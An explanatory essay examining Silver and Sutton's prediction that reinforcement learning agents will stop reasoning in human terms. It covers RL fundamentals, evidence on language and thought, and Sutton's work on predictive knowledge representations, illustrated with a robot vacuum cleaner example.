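# Human-interpretable concepts and the internal representations of reinforcement learning agents

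## Reinforcement learning agents and the claim that they will leave human terms behind

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and chess, and developers now use the same method to improve the language models behind chatbots.

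An agent stores what it has learned in a very large collection of numbers that nobody wrote. Researchers can read every number and still not know whether a chess program has anything like a player's idea of an exposed king. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents would stop reasoning solely in human terms. Both have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, and their prediction relies on its vocabulary.

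### Observation, action and reward

One example of a reinforcement learning agent is a robot vacuum cleaner in a small flat. At each step it receives an observation, made up of readings from its bumper, dust sensor and battery gauge. It then takes an action, which is to drive forward, turn left, turn right or head for the charging dock. Its designer has set the reward at one point for each gram of dust it collects and minus ten points for running out of battery away from the dock. The robot's experience is the full sequence of its observations, actions and rewards. Nobody shows it a correct route. At first it moves mostly at random, and training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

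Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this loop as two formulas. The agent keeps an internal state z, and a rule called the policy, π, turns that state into an action, aₜ = π(zₜ). The environment returns a new observation o, and the agent combines it with the old state and the action just taken to form the next state, zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), where SU means "state update". The robot needs such a state because one bump against a wall does not reveal which room it is in, though the last fifty readings together might. In chess, where the whole board is visible, the state can be little more than the current position. The state has to contain whatever helps the policy choose well, and the designer does not need to know what that is. Neither formula requires z to represent rooms, walls or a map.

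Reward measures the present step. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation in the long run. In Murphy's notation the value of a starting state s₀ is the expected sum of the rewards that the policy will collect from there:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Suppose the robot's battery is nearly empty and three grams of dust lie in the far corner. If the robot has an even chance of getting back to the dock afterwards, the trip is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × (3 − 10) = −2 points. Charging first earns nothing now but leads to the same three grams later, so it is worth 3 points. An agent that considered only the next reward would drive to the corner.

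Agents use these parts in different combinations. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of planning methods, describes some agents that learn a policy directly from experience and others that learn the value of each action and choose the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value function at the same time.

### World models, planning and tree search

Some agents also have a world model, meaning anything inside them that predicts what their actions will lead to. The robot's model might predict that driving six metres will collect three grams of dust and leave the battery at two per cent. An agent with a model can plan by forming possible courses of action and judging their predicted consequences before it acts. *Beyond Games* defines planning as simulating experience with a model, and distinguishes planning at the moment of decision from planning in the background.

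A robot without a world model may go to the dock at six per cent battery because docking at low charge has been rewarded before, while a robot with one may go because it predicts that it would otherwise be stranded. The trip looks the same in both cases, which is one reason researchers who want to know whether an agent plans have had to examine its internals as well as its behaviour.

The best-known form of planning is tree search. The current situation is the root of the tree, each available action is a branch, and the world model predicts the situation at the end of each branch, from which further branches grow. With four actions and ten steps, the robot would face more than a million sequences, and chess has far more. Monte Carlo tree search avoids working through all of them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as building its tree incrementally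 and asymmetrically. In each round, it follows the branches that look best so far, adds a new situation at the end, estimates how good that situation is, and passes the estimate back up to the branches that led there. Later rounds then mostly explore the branches with high estimates.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, combines this search with a neural network. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the value of positions, while the rules of the game serve as the world model. Its successor, MuZero, started without the rules and learned its own model. In both programs, the search is ordinary code that a programmer can read line by line, but the network that evaluates positions is much harder to interpret.

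### Activations, and why nobody gives them a meaning

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and the activations then vary with the observation the network receives.

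A unit in the vacuum cleaner's network might have two inputs, battery charge and distance to the dock, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose its weights are −2 for charge and 1.5 for distance. When the charge is 0.06 and the distance is 0.9, the activation is −0.12 + 1.35 = 1.23. With a full battery at the same distance, the total is negative, so the activation is zero. A person could reasonably label this unit "risk of being stranded".

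However, the person would be adding that label themselves, and the example is much simpler than anything in a real network. A unit deep inside a real network typically takes its inputs from hundreds of other units, which have no labels either. Training changes a weight when the change is expected to increase reward, regardless of whether the result matches a word. The designer defines the network's inputs as sensor readings and its outputs as actions, but the units in between compute whatever happened to earn reward during training.

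Older approaches to artificial intelligence did not have this difficulty. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (2020) contrasts symbolic systems, whose knowledge people must supply in advance, with learning systems, which acquire their own and mostly store it in an "analog and distributed" form. Distributed means that many units may jointly represent a single distinction, and that each unit may also help represent many others. A researcher who inspects units one at a time can therefore miss a distinction that the network as a whole represents reliably.

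An internal representation is a pattern in a network's activations that carries information about something and that the network uses. A human concept is a distinction that people already draw and can name or teach, such as whether a king is in check. Training may or may not produce internal representations that correspond to human concepts.

### Language models and chain of thought

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Post-training then adds some reinforcement learning, often using people's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of the model's replies. In the terms introduced above, the text so far is the observation, the next word is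 the action, and the reward comes from a person's rating or, in subjects such as mathematics, from an automatic check of the answer.

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so the chain can serve as a working memory. Silver and Sutton point out that in principle a model could carry out any algorithm this way. People can usually read the chain because it is in ordinary language, but the activations that produce each word are as unlabelled as those of a chess program.

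### The prediction

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, and is closer to a manifesto than a research paper. It describes an era of simulation, in which agents such as AlphaZero mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards, followed by an era of human data, in which language models became far more general by learning from what people had written. Silver and Sutton argue that agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves in that change, and that human data can take a system only so far. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

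In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from current ones in four ways. The agents will learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations; a health assistant might follow a user's sleep and activity over many months. They will act on the world and observe it through sensors, code and instruments as well as through dialogue. Their rewards will come from the measured consequences of their actions. And they will plan or reason about experience, "rather than reasoning solely in human terms".

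The third prediction helps to explain the fourth. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an action before seeing its consequences. For a cake recipe, they would rather have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted than have an expert score the recipe. An agent that depends on the expert's scores cannot find a recipe that the expert undervalues. Kahn gives the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Every expert commentator took AlphaGo's move for a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to its victory. Training on human ratings might well have taught AlphaGo to avoid such moves.

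The fourth prediction extends this complaint from rewards to thinking. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for computation, and they worry that a system trained to imitate human thought will inherit its errors. They propose world models as one way to tie an agent's thinking to the consequences of its actions. They support this forecast with argument and a few examples, but the chapter reports no experiment on what goes on inside a trained agent.

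Silver and Sutton acknowledge in one sentence that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make future systems "harder to interpret". That sentence directly follows a warning that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. The two problems would make each other worse. The chapter then lists three safety benefits, none of which would make an agent's reasoning easier to read: agents could adapt when they notice that people are unhappy with them, developers could correct a bad reward function over time, and the time needed for real-world experiments would slow progress.

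### Who is building such agents in 2026

Both men now lead companies devoted to the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, and has since hired several of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. The UK government has also invested. In its announcement, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, an official of the government's investment fund describes the goal as a system that discovers new knowledge "from its own experience, rather than ours". Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will have no pretraining at all. They write for Sequoia,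 a venture capital firm that has invested in the company, so their claim is better read as a statement of intent than as a description of an existing system.

Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent will always need to update its approximations of it. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that uses 20 watts of power and keeps learning while it runs.

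The lab shares its name with a design that Sutton presented in 2025. As Amii's *The OaK Architecture* summarises it, the agent continually creates its own abstractions in five steps. It constructs a feature, which is a distinction it can compute from its experience, and sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about. It then learns a behaviour that achieves the subtask, learns a model of where that behaviour leads, and plans with the model. A vacuum cleaner built this way might form a feature like "beside the skirting board" and plan with it. It might also form one that matches no distinction a person has ever drawn, and nothing in the five steps makes either outcome more likely.

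Neither company has yet shown that an agent can learn about the world in general from its own experience alone. The existing evidence comes from game-playing programs and language models, and it cannot count for or against the prediction until someone specifies what the prediction means. "Human terms" could refer to English sentences, to the concepts behind them, or to human ways of solving problems, and a system can share one of these with people without sharing another. AlphaProof, for example, writes proofs in a formal language that people designed, yet Silver and Sutton cite it as a system that works quite differently from human mathematicians. It is also unclear whether experience is an alternative to human terms, since people learned many of their own concepts from experience. Experiments have to determine which human concepts appear in trained agents' activations, which do not, and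 what the agents use instead.

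## Five things "reasoning in human terms" can mean

Silver and Sutton do not define "human terms". Their discussion moves between human language, steps that resemble human thinking, and training on human answers. At least five properties could make a piece of reasoning human, and the robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate them all:

- The medium is human when the intermediate steps are sentences in a language people speak. A robot that wrote "battery at six per cent, so dock first" before it moved would qualify.
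- The content is human when the variables in the reasoning match distinctions people draw, such as battery charge or distance to the dock. A list of numbers can carry these as well as a sentence can.
- The method is human when the steps copy the way people think. A person might rule out the far corner at a glance, where a program compares ten thousand routes.
- The origin is human when the system learned to reason this way from data that people produced, such as their writing, demonstrations or ratings.
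- The reasoning is legible when a person could follow it once someone had explained it. Students follow many proofs that they could never have found.

Content and method are the easiest to confuse. *Explainability Through Systematicity* separates them by noting that "thought" can mean either the activity of thinking or what someone thinks. Two people can both conclude that the robot will run out of power, one by arithmetic and the other by remembering what happened last time.

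### Four cases that separate them

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six Olympiad problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A trained reader will find familiar objects in these proofs, such as integers and functions, but the way AlphaProof finds them is less familiar. Its network proposes possible next steps, and a search tries very large numbers of them.

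AlphaProof's origin is partly human. Its own proofs vastly outnumber the human proofs it started with, but those human proofs probably shaped what it tried next.

In a chess program such as AlphaZero, people can follow the search more easily than the network's evaluation. Each branch of the search tree is a sequence of legal moves that any player can replay on a board. At the end of the branch, the network returns a number for how promising the position is. A player cannot tell from the number whether an exposed king or a weak pawn produced it, and only experiments on the network can show whether it depends on human chess concepts at all.

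A language model writes its chain of thought in human language, and developers have often tried to make its method of reasoning human too. Silver and Sutton list several techniques, including prompting models for human-like steps, training them on traces of human thinking and rewarding steps that match human examples. If developers instead reward only the correct final answer, the steps are free to change, and the text may drift from ordinary English or omit part of the computation behind the answer.

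In the last case, a person pictures a sofa turning in a doorway to see whether it will fit. The content and method are human, since a person is doing the reasoning, but the person need not think in sentences. They could explain the answer afterwards with a sketch.

| Case | Medium | Content | Method | Origin | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Formal language | Human in the written proofs | Large-scale search | Human proofs, then its own | A trained reader can follow each step |
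| AlphaZero's chess search | Moves and numbers | Human for moves, open for evaluations | Large-scale search | Games against itself | Moves yes, evaluations no |
| Chain of thought | Human language | Mostly human | Often imitates people | Human text, then rewards | Readable, perhaps incomplete |
| Person picturing a sofa | Mental imagery | Human | Human | Largely own experience | Yes, with a sketch |

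### How much human thought runs in words

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that wordless thinking, as in the sofa example, is common. If so, an agent could give up language without giving up most of human reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Some of these patients have lost both vocabulary and grammar, yet they can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy adults, a network of areas in the left hemisphere responds strongly when people understand or produce sentences, but responds little when they do mathematics or read computer code. Conversely, some genetic disorders impair reasoning while leaving language close to typical.

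Formal logic looked like a harder case, because arguments usually come in sentences. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two patients, S.A. and G.S., with extensive damage to their language areas. Both had trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers gave them pairs of number lists, such as [5, 7] and [7, 5, 7], and asked them to find the rule that turned the first into the second. S.A. found 19 rules out of 25 and G.S. found 39 out of 40, comparable to people without brain damage. On a test of visual patterns, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age. G.S. could also communicate a rule, such as reversing the numbers, by drawing it.

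Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy volunteers while they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Harder deductions produced no more activity in the language areas than easier ones. Finding the number rules produced a small extra response, but the response to sentences was more than four times as strong. The patients could not take the deduction test because it required reading, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans. There were also only two patients, though one clear case is enough to show that reasoning can survive the loss of grammar.

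Both patients had learned language normally and lost it as adults. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue that language had by then already shaped much of their thinking. They describe a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that earlier generations discovered and that hardly anyone could reinvent. Their clearest example is that people who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count. They also report that deaf children without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that such children suffer delays, but emphasise that the children can still learn mathematics and build chains of cause and effect.

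Lupyan and colleagues also cite evidence that aphasia often comes with weaker reasoning, and that interfering with people's use of language makes rules harder to learn. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes rarely damage only the language areas, and that many interference studies don't include an equally difficult nonverbal distraction for comparison. These replies are persuasive about what adults need in order to reason, but they don't address the claim about how people acquire concepts. Lupyan and colleagues grant that language can shape thought without being its medium. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They largely agree that thinking need not happen in sentences, and mainly dispute how much language contributes to how people acquire concepts.

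Other critics dispute the premises of the brain research. Fedorenko and colleagues define language as whatever lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, though Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, complains that they never define language or thought. Watumull uses a broader definition of language, an internal operation that combines elements into sets, which might include G.S.'s number rules. The narrower definition fits Silver and Sutton's claim better because they are writing about the text in a chain of thought. Drijvers, Small and Skipper object that language is spread widely across the brain and that common ways of analysing scans hide this. If they are right, low activity in the language network is weaker evidence, but the patients' scores do not depend on the scans.

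*Brain function in language and associated networks* discusses autistic children who speak little or not at all, a case that is harder to interpret. Some have non-verbal IQs in the normal range, yet their comprehension of meaning never reaches normal levels. Because autism affects much besides language, studying these children cannot isolate the effects of lacking language.

Some thinking does use words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, two people with brain implants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid. Nobody told them to count in words, but a decoder trained on silent speech detected number words that rose as they counted. *Language as a revisable control representation in human and artificial systems* treats such inner speech as an optional strategy that helps with some tasks, which fits both the implant results and the patients.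 A chain of thought in English therefore resembles one way that people think, and an agent that stops using English has not necessarily stopped reasoning as humans do.

### The universal-computer argument

Silver and Sutton's case against human language as a medium for thought has three premises:

1. A language model can write intermediate results into its own context and read them back, so in principle it can carry out any algorithm.
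2. Other media could do the same, and human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient of them.
3. A system that learns from experience can discover or improve a more efficient medium.

They conclude that powerful agents will think in something other than human language.

A universal computer can perform any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Real language models have a limited context, however, and the paper that Silver and Sutton cite concerns models with added memory. This affects their argument little, because they use the chain of thought only as a standard that other media could improve on. But if English can express every algorithm, another medium can be better only by needing fewer steps or less memory to reach an answer, or by being easier to learn.

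Research on human language supports the claim that something more efficient than natural language exists for reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that languages have adapted to communication. Frequent words tend to be short, and a word can have several meanings because listeners can tell from context which one is intended. Kean and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity makes sentences unreliable for formal inference. They note that language models do much better on some reasoning tasks when a system translates the problem into logic and passes it to a theorem solver.

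A serious objection draws on the work of Lupyan and colleagues. If a vocabulary is a store of abstractions built up over generations, an agent that gave up language might have to rediscover thousands of them. But an agent can keep an abstraction and drop the word for it, as people do when they write "9" for "nine". Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that mathematical reasoning produces no response in the brain's language areas. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect agents to keep human content, but a much weaker reason to expect them to keep English.

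Efficiency also depends on the task. Lean is excellent for checking a proof, but Silver and Sutton also imagine a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast, and Lean would be a poor medium for that decision. Their second premise is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where people long ago added notation to ordinary language.

AlphaProof supports the third premise less than Silver and Sutton suggest. It learned to prove theorems in Lean, which people had already designed as a general tool for checking proofs, rather than in a medium it discovered itself. Its success also doesn't show that a formal medium was necessary, because a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the next Olympiad, in July 2025, with proofs in ordinary language. Neural networks in general support the premise better, because they learn non-linguistic ways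 to compute. AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions through activations that contain no words, and a language model performs a great deal of such computation before it produces each word. Researchers are using latent reasoning to test whether this kind of computation can also replace written steps over a long chain of reasoning.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about the medium in which the agent reasons. A pattern of activations can represent "the king is in check", just as a person can picture a sofa without naming it. The argument gives no reason to think that an agent's concepts will be alien, or that a person could not follow its reasoning if it were translated well.

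### The inherited-error argument

Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent trained to imitate human thoughts, or to match the answers of human experts, may absorb the mistakes in them. Such an agent might have given an animist explanation of a physical problem 5,000 years ago, a theistic one 1,000 years ago and a Newtonian one 300 years ago. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. They conclude that an agent must also test its beliefs against the world, or it will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

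The premise that a model inherits the outlook of its sources can be tested almost directly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Given short descriptions of historical events, the model assigned lower probability to those about events after 1930, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s. It also did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans of old documents and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest.

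These results show that the model lacks later knowledge, but they don't show that it reasons fallaciously. The model was also not fully separated from modern text. It could give some details of the Second World War, and its developers used a present-day model, Claude, to help train it for conversation.

The same model could go slightly beyond its sources. When shown examples of Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930, it wrote a few correct programs. For example, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples.

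A second premise, that human data cannot expose the errors it contains, is doubtful because the written record of any period includes disagreements and observations that did not fit accepted views. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a small language model, was trained on text from before 1900 and then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for reasoning about findings that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test, but without a score from before the reinforcement learning, it is unclear how much the rewards helped. The model also ran no experiments. It read about findings chosen by people who already knew they were important. The project therefore better illustrates how human data might help correct inherited beliefs than how a model might learn from the world.

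AlphaProof shows that a system that starts from human reasoning need not keep human errors. It began with human proofs, but its proof checker rejects an invalid step even if every mathematician would have accepted it. Silver and Sutton point out that physics and medicine have no such checker apart from observation and experiment.

Silver and Sutton are also right that physics advanced through contact with the world, but the contact did not have to be first-hand. Albert Einstein learned from other people about the experiments and observations that cast doubt on Newtonian physics. An agent could likewise overturn an inherited belief by reading reports of results that contradict it, but only if somebody has already made the relevant observation. If everyone shares a mistake and nobody has tested it, an agent that cannot run or request experiments has to wait for someone who can. Silver and Sutton's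 argument is therefore strongest for the new scientific discoveries they most want agents to make, and weaker for the many tasks where people already have the evidence.

Silver and Sutton's historical examples raise a further difficulty. Newtonian mechanics still gives accurate answers about bridges, so an agent that inherited it would have a limited theory rather than a fallacious way of thinking. Animism is a clearer error, but people who held animist beliefs spent their lives dealing with weather, animals and disease, and had far more contact with the physical world than any language model. That experience did not correct their beliefs by itself. People eventually made progress by using experience in a disciplined way, making predictions that could fail and then checking them. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same, and acknowledge that this mirrors human scientific progress, so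 an agent that followed their advice might use a human method to discard much of what people believe.

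## What it is to reason about experience, and whether it excludes human concepts

Reasoning about experience has a more exact meaning in Sutton's technical work than in the 2025 chapter. His lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, separate two vocabularies for describing what an agent knows. Objective terms refer to things outside the agent, such as objects, people, places and distances. Experiential terms refer only to the agent's sensations, actions, rewards and time steps. Sutton's thesis is that "to know is to predict experience".

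Sutton argues that an agent gains information about the world only through its sensors and affects the world only through its actions, so everything it knows about the world must be a fact about its experience. He allows that designers may build in some knowledge, but he holds that this knowledge is also about experience. The step from how an agent gets information to what its knowledge is about is less secure than he suggests. Someone who hears about a fire by telephone learns of it only through sounds, but the fact they learn is about the fire.

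Sutton and Tanner (2004) already described the goal of representing world knowledge "in entirely predictive, grounded terms". An agent that achieved this might reason only about expected sensations, without referring to walls or people. The thesis therefore bears most directly on content, one of the five senses of "human terms". It excludes human concepts only if nobody can express those concepts as predictions.

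### State as a list of predictions

Designers have usually described an agent's internal state objectively, for instance as the probability that a robot is in each room. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh instead described it with predictions for tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability that the agent would see those observations if it took those actions.

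Their example has five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The agent always observes a 0, unless it resets when the system is already in the rightmost position, in which case it observes a 1. A person would naturally track which of the five positions the system is in, but the agent can instead track the probability of seeing a 1 if it resets now. This probability is 1 immediately after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls towards 0.2 with further floats. This prediction and a second one, for floating once and then resetting, are together all the agent needs to predict what comes next.

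Littman and colleagues proved that if a model with n hidden states describes an environment, n or fewer tests are enough to predict everything the model predicts. For each test, they list its probability of success from each hidden state. At most n of these lists can be linearly independent, so the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the predictions for the tests with independent lists. In the simple example, this method uses five tests. The version with two tests needs a more complicated rule for updating its predictions.

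The positions and the predictions thus describe the same situation, and an agent that switches from positions to predictions loses no information about its future observations. The theorem doesn't show that an agent could find the right tests from experience, and the paper leaves that question to later work.

### General value functions

A test specifies every step, but a person who expects to hit a wall rarely needs to know exactly when. General value functions allow looser predictions. They estimate the future total of any signal the agent can compute, whereas an ordinary value function estimates future reward. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a player who wants to know how many more moves a game will last. The signal is 1 for each move, whoever wins.

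Three choices define the prediction in the form that Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, use. The signal C is the quantity to predict, the policy π is the way of behaving that the prediction assumes, and the discount γ determines how much less a later signal counts. With a constant discount, the value of a situation s is:

v(s) = E[Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + … | sₜ = s, actions follow π]

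The discount can also change from step to step. If it drops to zero when a certain event happens, the prediction ends there.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's signal is 1 when its bumper hits something and 0 otherwise. The policy is to drive forward, the discount is 0.9, and the first bump ends the prediction. If the robot will hit a wall on its third step, the correct value is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The value rises to 0.9 after one step and to 1 after two. In an endless open space, it would be 0.

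The robot can learn these numbers without anyone labelling a wall. Early in training it might predict 0.5 at the first position and 0.9 at the second. When it moves from the first to the second without a bump, the better estimate for the first position is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The old estimate was 0.31 too low, so a robot that corrects a tenth of each error would raise it to 0.531. This method, called temporal-difference learning, uses each prediction to improve the one before it.

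"There is a wall ahead" can be restated as "if I drive forward, my bumper will soon register a hit", which the robot can check by driving forward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues call such knowledge accurate to the extent that the predicted number matches the mathematically defined value. The prediction can be accurate even if the robot turns away, because it concerns what would happen under the policy of driving forward.

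A single number still doesn't fully capture "a wall three steps ahead". A bump that is certain to happen on the third step gives 0.81, but so does a 90 per cent chance of a bump on the second. Another prediction, with a discount of 0.5, would distinguish the two cases, giving 0.25 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Even a simple spatial concept may therefore correspond to a group of predictions.

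Sutton, Modayil and colleagues tried the method on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetism and nearby objects. It learned to predict how many steps of about 30 milliseconds remained before it came close to an obstacle. It also learned to predict how long its wheels would take to stop on carpet, and it adjusted the prediction when the experimenters held it in the air and later put it on a wooden floor. The method can learn from fragments of relevant experience, so the robot could learn about driving forward even though it also spent time reversing and resting. People chose what the robot would predict, however, and the paper only sketches how the robot might use the predictions.

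### A doorway made from a touch sensor

A bump is close to raw sensation, but most human concepts are much further from it. In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) used a detailed thought experiment to try to get part of the way from sensation to those concepts. Ring wrote the paper around 2013, after years of work with Sutton. In it, an imaginary robot with wheels, a camera and a finger with a touch sensor builds its knowledge in twelve layers of predictions about predictions.

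The first useful prediction is whether the robot would feel something if it extended its finger. The second is whether it could turn on the spot and then touch something with its finger, and the third is how far it would have to roll forward before it could do so. A wall is then something the robot can roll alongside for several steps while keeping it within reach on one side. A room is a place where walls are close in four directions. In a doorway, the robot can quickly reach something on its left and on its right, and rolling forward would soon bring it into a room. A kitchen could be a place where the robot has a particular set of expectations about nearby walls and doorways.

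All these predictions ultimately concern what the finger would feel. Ring admits that his concept of a doorway only partly matches the ordinary one, although further predictions could bring it closer. His robot's notion of distance is more private than the human one because it counts the robot's own forward movements. A robot with larger wheels would measure a different distance for the same stretch of floor.

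Ring chose every prediction by hand and assumed a perfect learning method with all the experience it needed. His construction is good evidence that predictions can express concepts like "doorway", but it gives no evidence that an agent would form those concepts on its own, because Ring already knew what a doorway was when he chose the predictions.

### Planning in larger steps

People usually plan in terms of activities such as leaving the room or going to the shops, rather than individual movements. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options to let agents do something similar. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. For example, the option "open the door" can start when a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open.

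To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of its results. For an option o that starts in situation s and lasts k steps, the model has two parts:

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ]

p(s, o, s′) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps)

The first part predicts the reward along the way. The second predicts where the option will end, and it gives less weight to later arrivals. Suppose "go to the doorway" takes the robot two steps half the time and four steps otherwise. With a discount of 0.9, the second part gives the doorway a weight of ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.73. If being at the doorway is worth 10 points and the robot collects nothing on the way, the option is worth about 7.3 points. The planner gets this figure without simulating each turn of the wheels.

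Sutton, Precup and Singh tested options in a simulated grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The planning method repeatedly updated the estimated value of every square, starting from a goal in one of the hallways. After two updates with single-step moves, most squares still had no useful value. With options for going to the nearest hallways, two updates produced a complete and optimal plan. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the agent also needed single steps.

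The predictions in this example are about the agent's experience, but the hallways are a human idea. The researchers divided the space into rooms and supplied the hallway options, along with accurate models of them. Another designer, or the agent itself, could have chosen different places for the options to end. Options therefore let an agent reason at the scale of human concepts, but the concepts it uses may come from people or from the agent.

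### The health assistant

Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to a person's health. To choose between recommending a gym and a podcast, their imagined assistant uses a world model that predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each recommendation. The model also predicts future conversations with the user.

Suppose the model predicts that regular gym visits would add 30 minutes of sleep a night, but also predicts a 60 per cent chance that the user will reply "I don't have time" and never go. It predicts that the podcast would add only 10 minutes, but that the user is 90 per cent likely to listen. The expected gains are 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes for the gym and 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes for the podcast, so an assistant judging by sleep alone would recommend the gym. If the user goes and sleeps no better, the model's prediction should change to reflect the measurements.

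Human terms appear throughout this example. The user replies in English, and the assistant may need to distinguish a lack of time from a lack of interest to predict the reply well. Sleep is also a category people chose to measure. If the user asks the assistant to "improve my fitness", the reward function would have to turn that request into some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. In a footnote they write that experience and human data are "not exact opposites", and give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. They also say that planning and language-model reasoning can be combined. A language model could propose each action in a plan, simulate its consequences or evaluate them. For the health assistant, it could write the user's likely reply to each recommendation. Their argument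 therefore does not require an experiential agent to do without human language or concepts.

### What predictions can and cannot express

Some human concepts translate naturally into predictions. Ring treats "my keys are in my pocket" as the prediction that he would feel the keys if he put his hand there. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn "near an obstacle" as the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement. A second prediction could then use the first, for example to estimate whether the robot would be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end. In these cases, the human concept and the prediction can group situations in much the same way.

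Other useful predictions have no name in any human language. Modayil and colleagues (2012) describe a robot that learned thousands of accurate predictions, ten times a second, about all its sensors and many of its internal variables over several timescales. The vacuum cleaner might predict the total current in its left motor over the next half-second if it keeps turning right. This prediction has no name, but it might help the robot notice that it is about to get stuck, and its description is easy enough to understand.

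Predictions are harder to understand when they refer to other predictions. Without the word "wall", a person reading Ring's later layers would have to follow a long chain of rolling, turning and reaching. The word sums up the chain because people already have the concept. If an agent built an equally deep prediction with no human counterpart, people would have no word to sum it up, even if every step in its definition were clear. They might then invent one, as scientists often have.

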